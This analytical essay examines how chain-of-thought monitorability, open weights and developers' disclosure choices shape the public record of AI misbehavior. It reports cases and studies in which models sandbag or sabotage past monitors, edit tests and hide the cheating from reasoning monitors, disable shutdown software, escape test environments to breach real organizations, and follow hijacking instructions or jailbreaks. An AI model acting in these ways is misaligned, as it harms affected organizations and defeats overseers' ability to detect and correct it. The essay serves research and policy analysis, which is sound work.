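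The detection rate can also change from one model version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra, its new flagship model, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. The card described "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could sandbag without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

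In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. If those flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, the difference could be partly due to the monitor catching a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior and 60% of Astra's, with hardly any false alarms, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved about two thirds as often as Sol. Detection would explain the whole difference only if the share caught for Astra were half the share caught for Sol.

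OpenAI also has evidence that depends less on what Astra writes in its reasoning. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or deleting data. And most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. So Astra may well be better behaved than Sol, but we can't tell by how much from the number of flags alone.

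The correction is especially unreliable when misbehavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of 1,000 runs, and the observer catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, the observer will flag about 57 runs, of which only 8 are real cases. If the observer believes the false-positive rate is 4%, the corrected estimate will be that the model misbehaves in 2.3% of its runs, more than twice the true rate. If the observer believes it is 6%, the estimate will be negative. When false alarms outnumber real cases, checking each flagged run by hand is more useful than correcting the total.

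Researchers could not correct the public record this way even if they knew s and f exactly, because the formula starts from a share of all runs, and the total number of runs is unknown for most entries. Controlled tests have a known total, but researchers still need to measure detection separately for each model. For a closed model, they can measure it both with and without the reasoning only if the developer lets them read the reasoning.

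## What open weights and restricted release do to the record

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test, without the developer's permission, how often its misbehavior is detected with and without access to its reasoning. Others can repeat the test. Findings about open models are therefore easier to check than findings about closed ones, and there will probably be more of them even if open and closed models behave identically. The record on closed models depends more on what developers choose to report and on whether anyone outside the company notices the damage a model causes.

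### Why open models attract more findings

Suppose a model has a flaw that any one research team has a 10% chance of finding. If only one outside team can test the model, the flaw will probably stay unknown. If 20 teams test it independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average two teams will find it, so someone who counts reports may count the same flaw twice.

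More teams test models with published weights because they don't have to work within a hosted service's filters and terms of use. Later teams can also check a finding on the same version. If a developer changes or withdraws a hosted model, outsiders may no longer be able to confirm what was found.

Some findings require access to a model's weights. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who examined models' internal activity and found that the models often settle on an answer early in the chain of thought, then go on writing as if they were still working it out. Someone reading only the text would not see this. If a closed model does the same thing, only its developer can find out.

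Having the same weights doesn't guarantee the same result, because testers can make mistakes when they install a model. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI used a lower-precision version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out setup errors, which a less careful tester could blame on the model. Even so, CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

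Researchers' choice of models also affects which developers appear in the literature. Young's March 2026 study of thinking tokens covered only open-weight models, and eight of the twelve came from Chinese developers. The study therefore has no results for Claude, Gemini or the models OpenAI hosts. A reader who mistook the list for a survey of the industry might conclude that it is mainly Chinese models that leave hints out of their answers.

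Some findings about open models don't depend on access to their weights. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API, without funding or special access from the company. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, although it often appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. Outsiders could run similar tests on any closed model with a public API if its terms and filters allowed them.

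Some Chinese developers have begun to withhold their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. If researchers publish fewer findings about the new model, that alone won't be evidence that it behaves better than the earlier ones.

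### Comparing a bare model with a filtered product

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a hosted service can add separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. CAISI calls the trained refusals model-level safeguards and the added programs system-level safeguards. Someone who downloads a model gets the trained refusals but has to supply any added programs themselves.

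Suppose an open model and a closed model would each carry out 40 of 100 harmful requests, and the closed model's provider adds a filter that stops 36 of those 40. Testing the unfiltered open model against the closed product would give compliance rates of 40% and 4%. Those rates correctly describe what a user could get from each, but without the filter both models would comply 40% of the time.

In its best-known comparison, from September 2025, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

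CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in one of these tests, R1 tried to send users' two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

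TechRepublic also says that CAISI ran the models from local weights, so that the results reflect the base systems. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published weights for GPT-5 or Opus 4. NIST didn't say in its announcement whether the providers' filters were on. It also combined the American models into one jailbreak figure, which hides the most useful comparison, between gpt-oss and R1-0528. Both have open weights, so a large gap between them would be hard to blame on missing filters.

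The choice of models was political as well as technical. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying "American AI dominates". According to an article in Just Security, CAISI has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. This focus adds findings about Chinese models to the record for reasons unrelated to the models' conduct, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

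By 2026 the DeepSeek results were mostly of historical interest, and CAISI was describing its methods much more explicitly. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through an API, with the providers' filters on for the safeguard and hijacking tests and off for the capability tests. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any filters, as a company hosting them itself might. All the models still had their refusal training.

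GLM-5.2 did surprisingly well under these conditions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and none succeeded, although automated searches for new attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. However, it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose.

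CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models in the assessment without a provider's filter, and GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the others against both hijacking and jailbreaks. The differences must therefore come largely from the models. They also make it unlikely that open weights alone explain R1-0528's poor results in 2025, though CAISI used different attacks that year.

The comparison with American products is harder to interpret. If GPT-5.5 stops helping with an exploit, either the model refused or a filter cut it off. CAISI measured capability using versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards. Running the safeguard tests on those versions too would have shown whether the model or a filter was responsible.

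In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had turned off the American models' filters, so the 28.5 average measures skill and doesn't show how often the public products would have helped.

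CAISI followed these reports on 17 September with an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.

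The table shows how the conditions in these tests differed.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models | What a gap can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, capabilities of GLM-5.2 | On CAISI's servers, trained refusals intact | Through an API, provider's filters off | Mainly the models' abilities |
| CAISI, safeguards and hijacking, GLM-5.2 | The same | Through an API, provider's filters on | The models and the filters |
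| UK AISI / CAISI, cyber skills of Kimi K3 | With K3's own safeguards | Provider's filters off | Mainly the models' abilities |
| Fasano and colleagues, safeguards of GLM-5.3 | As released, and with refusals removed | Claude with its safeguards on | The models, the filters and the attacker's access to the weights |

### Dangerous to release, or badly behaved?

Some people would reply that the comparison with a filtered product is fair, because attackers will use whatever they can get. Even if a closed model would comply just as readily without its filter, that doesn't help an attacker who can't remove the filter. The article in Just Security calls the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak and the threat to American national security real. It reports that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it for various kinds of help with hacking and online fraud.

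There is also evidence of actual harm. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. Open weights also help defenders. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack in July 2026. But the missing filters make a real difference to the risk, and a government deciding which models its agencies may use has good reason to test them as people will run them.

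Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the officially released GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. Its refusal rate fell to 6% after the researchers altered the weights to remove its refusals. Outsiders can't do this to Claude because they don't have its weights. Since the drop came from the researchers' changes, it doesn't show that the released GLM-5.3 behaves worse than Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in emphasizing the danger of open weights, because it competes with Z.ai and has kept its own most capable cyber models closed.

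A model that helps a hacker is doing what its user asked. It may be violating its developer's wishes, but it isn't deceiving its user, as the assistant in the contract example did. Hijacking is closer to that kind of misbehavior because the agent works against its own user, though someone else has tricked it. Counting failures to refuse, hijackings and lies together gives open models a longer record of misbehavior, but it doesn't show that they are less honest.

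Some tests of open models examine the model's own conduct. Irregular, an AI security company, tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on problems that involved finding flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. No instruction prohibited this, and Irregular had also seen closed models do it. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly copied such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

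Missing filters can't explain this result, because GLM-5.3 broke a rule its user had set. But the article doesn't report how closed models responded to the same rule, so the result isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 is worse than they are.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

Outsiders usually can't investigate a closed developer's internal tests, even when agents in those tests attack other organizations. Three cases from 2026 show how such attacks became known.

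Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The third case is an OpenAI agent's reported breach of an Australian government health portal. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* attributes the news to Australia and gives no date for the breach.

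| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role soon after 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health portal | No date given | No date given | August or September | Australia |

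In two of the three cases, the victim was the first to disclose the attack. In the third, AISI noticed and reported that its agents had attacked a GitHub project during tests it was running. Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often victims are the first to disclose, and they exclude any attack that neither the victim nor the developer noticed or disclosed.

The Hugging Face attack was public three days after it ended, but OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI could in principle have read everything those agents wrote, including the more than 70,000 messages and files that METR's August investigation counted them exchanging on an unauthorized board. Complete access to its models therefore does not guarantee that a developer will notice misbehavior quickly. If the agents had attacked a less vigilant organization, or done something equally unauthorized inside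 OpenAI's own network, the public might have learned about it much later.

Anthropic's case took longer to reach the public. If one of the breaches happened in April, about three months or more passed before the disclosure. Anthropic may not have known about the breach for part of that time, and may have spent part of it investigating or deciding what to say. If it didn't know, its monitoring was too weak, while a long silence after it found out would mean that the public record lagged behind the company's own. Either way, someone comparing models in June would have found none of these breaches in Anthropic's public record.

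Anthropic eventually published them, apparently without being forced to by a victim or a journalist. The Australian case is less informative about delay, but it shows that a developer can't always control when an incident becomes public once the agent has reached someone else's computers.

### What downloading a model doesn't reveal

Open weights don't give outsiders a better view of what happened during a developer's own training and testing. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal evaluation. If agents at a Chinese company had done the same, researchers could later download the finished model without learning anything about the attack. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that the company would tell the public. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to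 the authorities but not to the public, and the United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either.

Colville searched Chinese developers' published technical papers for incidents. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed their developers' own infrastructure. None mentions an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked another organization. Such incidents may not have happened, or they may have gone unreported. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases.

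Formal safety results are also scarce. According to the Indian Express, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies up to 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%). Nine of those models had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But a catalogue like METR's, which relied heavily on system cards, would include few cases from companies that publish so little.

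Outside tests and developers' reports therefore produce different kinds of records. In September 2026, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. The Straits Times adds that, unlike in the American incidents, there was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control. That contrast may partly reflect real differences in conduct or capability, but we would also expect it if outsiders test Chinese models heavily while their developers disclose little about internal incidents.

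The contrast is also imperfect. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI testing environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites. AISI could observe the breakout because it was running the test.

Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to trace an attack to the model responsible. OpenAI could compare the Hugging Face attack with records of its own agents. If someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server and it attacks a stranger, the victim may see the damage without knowing which model caused it, and Z.ai has no log to check. Publishing weights can therefore add many test findings to a model's record while keeping some of its real-world incidents out.

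## Does openness cost developers, and do they show less as a result?

If publishing weights, reasoning or test results adds to a model's record of misbehavior, its developer has a reason to publish less. A transparency penalty is any loss of reputation or business, or any added regulation, that a developer suffers for revealing misbehavior, beyond what it suffers for the misbehavior itself. Bad press after a disclosure doesn't prove that such a penalty exists, because people may be objecting only to what the model did.

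The best evidence would come from two developers whose models behaved identically, where only one developer disclosed the behavior. If that developer lost more customers or attracted more regulation, the difference would be the penalty for disclosure. No real pair matches exactly, but a few come close.

Whether silence pays depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer an amount L. If the developer keeps quiet and someone else reveals the incident, it loses L plus an extra amount E for the concealment. If the probability of exposure is q, the expected cost of silence is q(L + E). This is less than L whenever:

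q < L / (L + E)

If concealment doubles the loss when an incident is exposed, a developer can expect to lose less by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%, or below 25% if concealment quadruples the loss. Exposure is fairly likely after an attack on another company, because the victim may notice it. A dishonest plan in a hidden chain of thought, with no visible damage, will probably never come out unless the developer reports it. A penalty would therefore discourage disclosure most when outsiders have no other source of information.

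### Reactions to two system cards

The blackmail finding in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 produced alarmed headlines in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, describes a social media backlash over another finding, that the model might report its users to the authorities. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Before the launch, however, one of Anthropic's product leads had told her that publishing safety standards would put pressure on all developers to improve.

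Goldman's examples of poor disclosure came before this backlash, so they can't be effects of it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and one expert called the card "meager".

Later events don't clearly support her prediction either. OpenAI published its joint tests with Anthropic that summer, and in 2026 it reported that its new flagship was harder to monitor. Anthropic kept describing incidents in detail and supplied most of the public cases in METR's catalogue. Google and Meta supplied none, which is what Goldman feared, but Google, at least, had been slow to disclose before anyone attacked Anthropic for its openness.

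The second backlash, in June 2026, was about Anthropic's own conduct more than its model's. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Users learned this from the 319-page system card. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized within days and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, saying that its terms prohibit using the model to build competing AI systems and citing national security.

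The critics objected to what Anthropic did, not to its disclosure in the system card. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the developer of the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. Others objected that Anthropic had applied the restriction secretly, and Anthropic responded by telling users more. Still, the critics might never have known about the restriction without the card, so a competitor that did the same thing and left it out of its documentation could have avoided the criticism.

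Specialists who compare several system cards can partly correct for this. The Norwegian research institute Simula did so in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data. It also criticized the hidden restriction and said that Anthropic had placed some declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. For example, the card reported AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. But Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treated such declines as an industry-wide problem.

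### Four developers and one testing company

Events in the summer of 2026 came closer to the ideal comparison. Irregular, a security company, was testing models in simulated company networks that should have had no internet access but did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged incidents linked to its tests.

Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies in May. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it guessed the password for one company, which had the same name as a fictional company in the test, and found login details for the other two in public repositories. Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, but Google did not confirm them publicly until September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

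| Developer | How the public found out | What the model did, by the available accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then disclosed its role | A large group of agents coordinated an attack |
| Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it | Claude continued after realizing that the companies were real |
| Meta | Meta disclosed it | No escape from a secure test environment and no advanced cyberattack |
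| Google | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Google confirmed it | Gemini stopped after realizing that the companies were real |

The descriptions of the Claude and Meta cases come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which relays Meta's own account of its case.

Google said it did not need to announce the breaches because Gemini had caused no damage and its safety training had worked. Google did make sure the three affected companies knew. The claim that Gemini stopped once it understood the situation is partly about what the model was thinking, so outsiders would need its logs, and preferably its reasoning, to check the claim.

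After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both companies pause development. Google had not yet disclosed its own breaches, which spared it some of this pressure for about seven weeks. When the news came out, Google was criticized for its secrecy, a complaint the others had mostly avoided. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google "kept it quiet for months", although Google had known only since late July.

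It's hard to say how much of the difference was due to disclosure. The escape of more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which coordinated before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have alarmed people more than Gemini's three breaches even if both companies had announced their incidents on the same day. OpenAI also isn't a good example of voluntary openness, since Hugging Face made the attack public first. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* describes OpenAI as slow to disclose what had happened, so some of the criticism of OpenAI was for showing too little.

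There is little evidence that regulators penalize developers for openness. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That disclosure therefore can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to examine.

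### What Anthropic's growth can and can't rule out

Anthropic has published more about its models' misbehavior than its main competitors have, and its business has grown rapidly. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from about $1 billion in early 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that by June 2026 the company was worth $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public.

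This makes a ruinous penalty very unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had published less. If disclosure had driven away 5% of its customers, the loss wouldn't be noticeable in a 47-fold increase. Businesses may also buy a model because it writes good code and care little about how it behaves in a staged test.

The US government has taken harsh action against Anthropic, but its stated reasons did not include the company's reports of model misbehavior. The Department of War labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An export-control directive later led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and Simula reports that the directive cited national security.

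Some outside organizations reward disclosure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives developers a point for each indicator they satisfy on a list. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic points for explaining how it acquires data, how website owners can refuse its crawler, and how users learn that their data may be used in training. Anthropic gets no points for the other 15 of the first 18 indicators, which cover matters such as the size, sources and languages of its training data. For most of these, Anthropic told Stanford that it was withholding the information to protect its competitive position, which evidently mattered more to it than a better score.

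### Training a model to write better-looking reasoning

A developer can also reduce embarrassment by training the model to write nothing offensive or alarming in its chain of thought, and has an incentive to do so if users can read the raw text. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers tested what such training might do.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, begins with a model that OpenAI was then training on programming tasks. The model earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it found two ways to pass them without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the software skip them. An older model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.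 For the early exit alone, the detection rate rose from 40% to 93%.

The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. It could edit the tests but was told not to. They counted a run as cheating if the finished code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This let them measure cheating without relying on the monitor. At first they rewarded the model only for passing. It cheated increasingly often and wrote openly about its plans, so a monitor that read only its reasoning soon caught nearly every case.

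Next, they trained another copy that earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. This copy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one example, the model reasoned about which files to inspect and how to fix the problem, as an ordinary programmer would, then rewrote a test so that it would always pass.

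The effect on a model's record could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such training reduces cheating from 50% to 30% of 1,000 runs while the monitor's detection rate falls from 95% to 2%. The monitor would catch 475 cases before the training and 6 after it. Anyone who saw only those counts would think cheating had almost disappeared, although it had fallen only from 500 cases to 300.

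The experiment has limits. The monitor could not see the model's actions, and anyone who looks at the code can easily spot an edited test. More complicated cheating may require the model to plan in writing, which would make it harder to hide. Early in training, the extra pressure led the model to do more honest work without cheating any more than the other copy. But it is hard for a developer to know when to stop applying that pressure, because developers usually can't measure the real amount of cheating. Baker and colleagues could because they had designed the tasks for that purpose.

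They recommend leaving the chain of thought alone, even if performance suffers somewhat, and showing users a summary written by a second model. Users would then get some information, and the developer wouldn't need to make the raw reasoning presentable. This may not remove the pressure completely, because if users see the summaries when choosing between answers, and the developer trains on those choices, the model could still learn to avoid reasoning that looks bad in a summary.

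OpenAI had been hiding raw reasoning for six months when its researchers published this argument, so the result supported an existing policy. But the experiment also identifies a real drawback of showing reasoning, which is that a developer has to tolerate ugly text in public or risk making its own monitoring much less useful.

### The same mistake at two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both later accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to the systems that scored the models during training. Because Anthropic reported this first, the two cases come close to a comparison of developers that did the same thing but differed in how they disclosed it.

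Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety group Redwood Research responded with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The group thanked Anthropic for its openness but criticized it for failing to prevent the problem after an earlier error of the same kind. It estimated that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to produce. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

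In May 2026, after building software to scan its past training runs, OpenAI disclosed that some of its scoring models had also read chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected scorer was used in 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood again welcomed the disclosure, and OpenAI added information to its report in response to Redwood's questions.

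Anthropic briefly looked worse than OpenAI on this point, although both had made a similar mistake. The penalty was an unfavorable comparison in a specialist publication, which lasted until OpenAI published its own findings. Anthropic's mistake did affect a larger share of training, and it was a repeat. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its mistake earlier because it had not yet looked in the right place, but this protected its reputation as well as deliberate concealment would have.

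OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores or on how easily monitors could follow the models' reasoning. Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about the risk of deploying the affected models. The remaining worry was that training had suppressed rare remarks. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the scorer marked it down each time, that would be only 0.0015% of all runs. This is too few to change an average, but the training might be long enough to teach the model to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the probability that training had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

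Such training could distort comparisons between the two companies' models. One Redwood researcher guesses that Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this mostly to ordinary training on Claude's answers, which may carry over into its reasoning, and less to the accidents. If he is right, a reader with full access to both companies' chains of thought would still find fewer incriminating remarks from Claude, even when the models behaved the same way.

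### The reasons developers give for hiding reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the model's chain of thought from users. It said that a hidden chain could help it monitor models for signs of behavior such as manipulating the user. For this to work, the model had to be free to write whatever it was thinking, so OpenAI could not train the chain to follow its content policies or please users. It also did not want to show users a chain without that training. The other factors it listed were user experience and competitive advantage.

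OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and customers objected at once. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was "not at all happy" with the decision. He took OpenAI's mention of "competitive advantage" to mean that it didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning. Developers can therefore lose goodwill by hiding reasoning as well as by showing it.

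Anthropic made the opposite choice in February 2025, when it showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning. It said that users could check answers more easily, that researchers could look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answers, and that many people would find the reasoning interesting. It warned that the reasoning might sound colder than Claude's normal answers because it had not been trained to have Claude's usual character. Anthropic also warned that attackers could use the reasoning to plan jailbreaks and, more speculatively, that models might learn to hide thoughts they expected people to see. It called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

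When Anthropic switched to reasoning summaries with Claude 4, customers who needed the full text could ask its sales team, according to its June 2025 documentation. Anthropic said it summarized the reasoning to prevent misuse. For the newer models that return no reasoning text by default, Anthropic says one benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support page from late 2026, says that Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop other companies from training their own models on it without permission. Some customers had got around the encryption by editing the earlier part of a conversation, which could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. On several recent models, the API now rejects such edited requests from accounts created since 31 August 2026, unless the customer agrees to have the earlier reasoning removed. On Fable 5.2 and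 Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to all accounts.

The companies don't mention bad publicity in these explanations. They might not admit to that motive, but the timing also makes it unlikely to be the original cause. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the day it released the model. Anthropic introduced reasoning summaries in the same launch as the system card with the blackmail finding, so the reaction to that card can't have prompted them. Competition explains the pattern better. DeepSeek showed its models' raw reasoning and invited others to train on it, while Anthropic encrypts the raw text and prohibits such training.

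### Rules that would apply to every developer

If only some developers report misbehavior, they will look worse than those that don't. A rule that applies to all developers would remove much of that disadvantage, and several governments have introduced reporting duties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

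These duties apply whether or not a company values openness, but they cover little of what is in the public record. California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a danger of catastrophe. Gemini's three breaches, as Google describes them, probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would an assistant's lie about having read a contract. The reports also go to officials, and California keeps them confidential. It plans to publish only anonymized summaries, so readers won't be able to use them to compare companies.

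A reporting duty also doesn't cover incidents that a developer never detects. It may even favor companies that monitor their models poorly, because they have less to report. OpenAI discovered its training mistake only after building a tool to search for it. Illinois has turned to audits, which could help if auditors examine how well a company looks for misbehavior as well as what it has found, but not if they only check paperwork.

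Financial Express reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported common standards for reporting serious incidents. If such standards had required all four of Irregular's customers to report under the same conditions, Google could not have decided for itself that its case didn't need disclosure. Google would have had to disclose it under a standard that covered every unauthorized entry into a real company, but not under one that exempted incidents in which the model stopped by itself.

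Giving outside evaluators the raw reasoning doesn't expose it to competitors or require developers to make it presentable to customers. Evaluators could also measure detection rates for each model. METR's pilot showed that developers can provide this access, but participation was voluntary. A requirement meant to allow comparison between models would have to set the list of models in advance and make developers publish the results for all of them, including the total number of runs.

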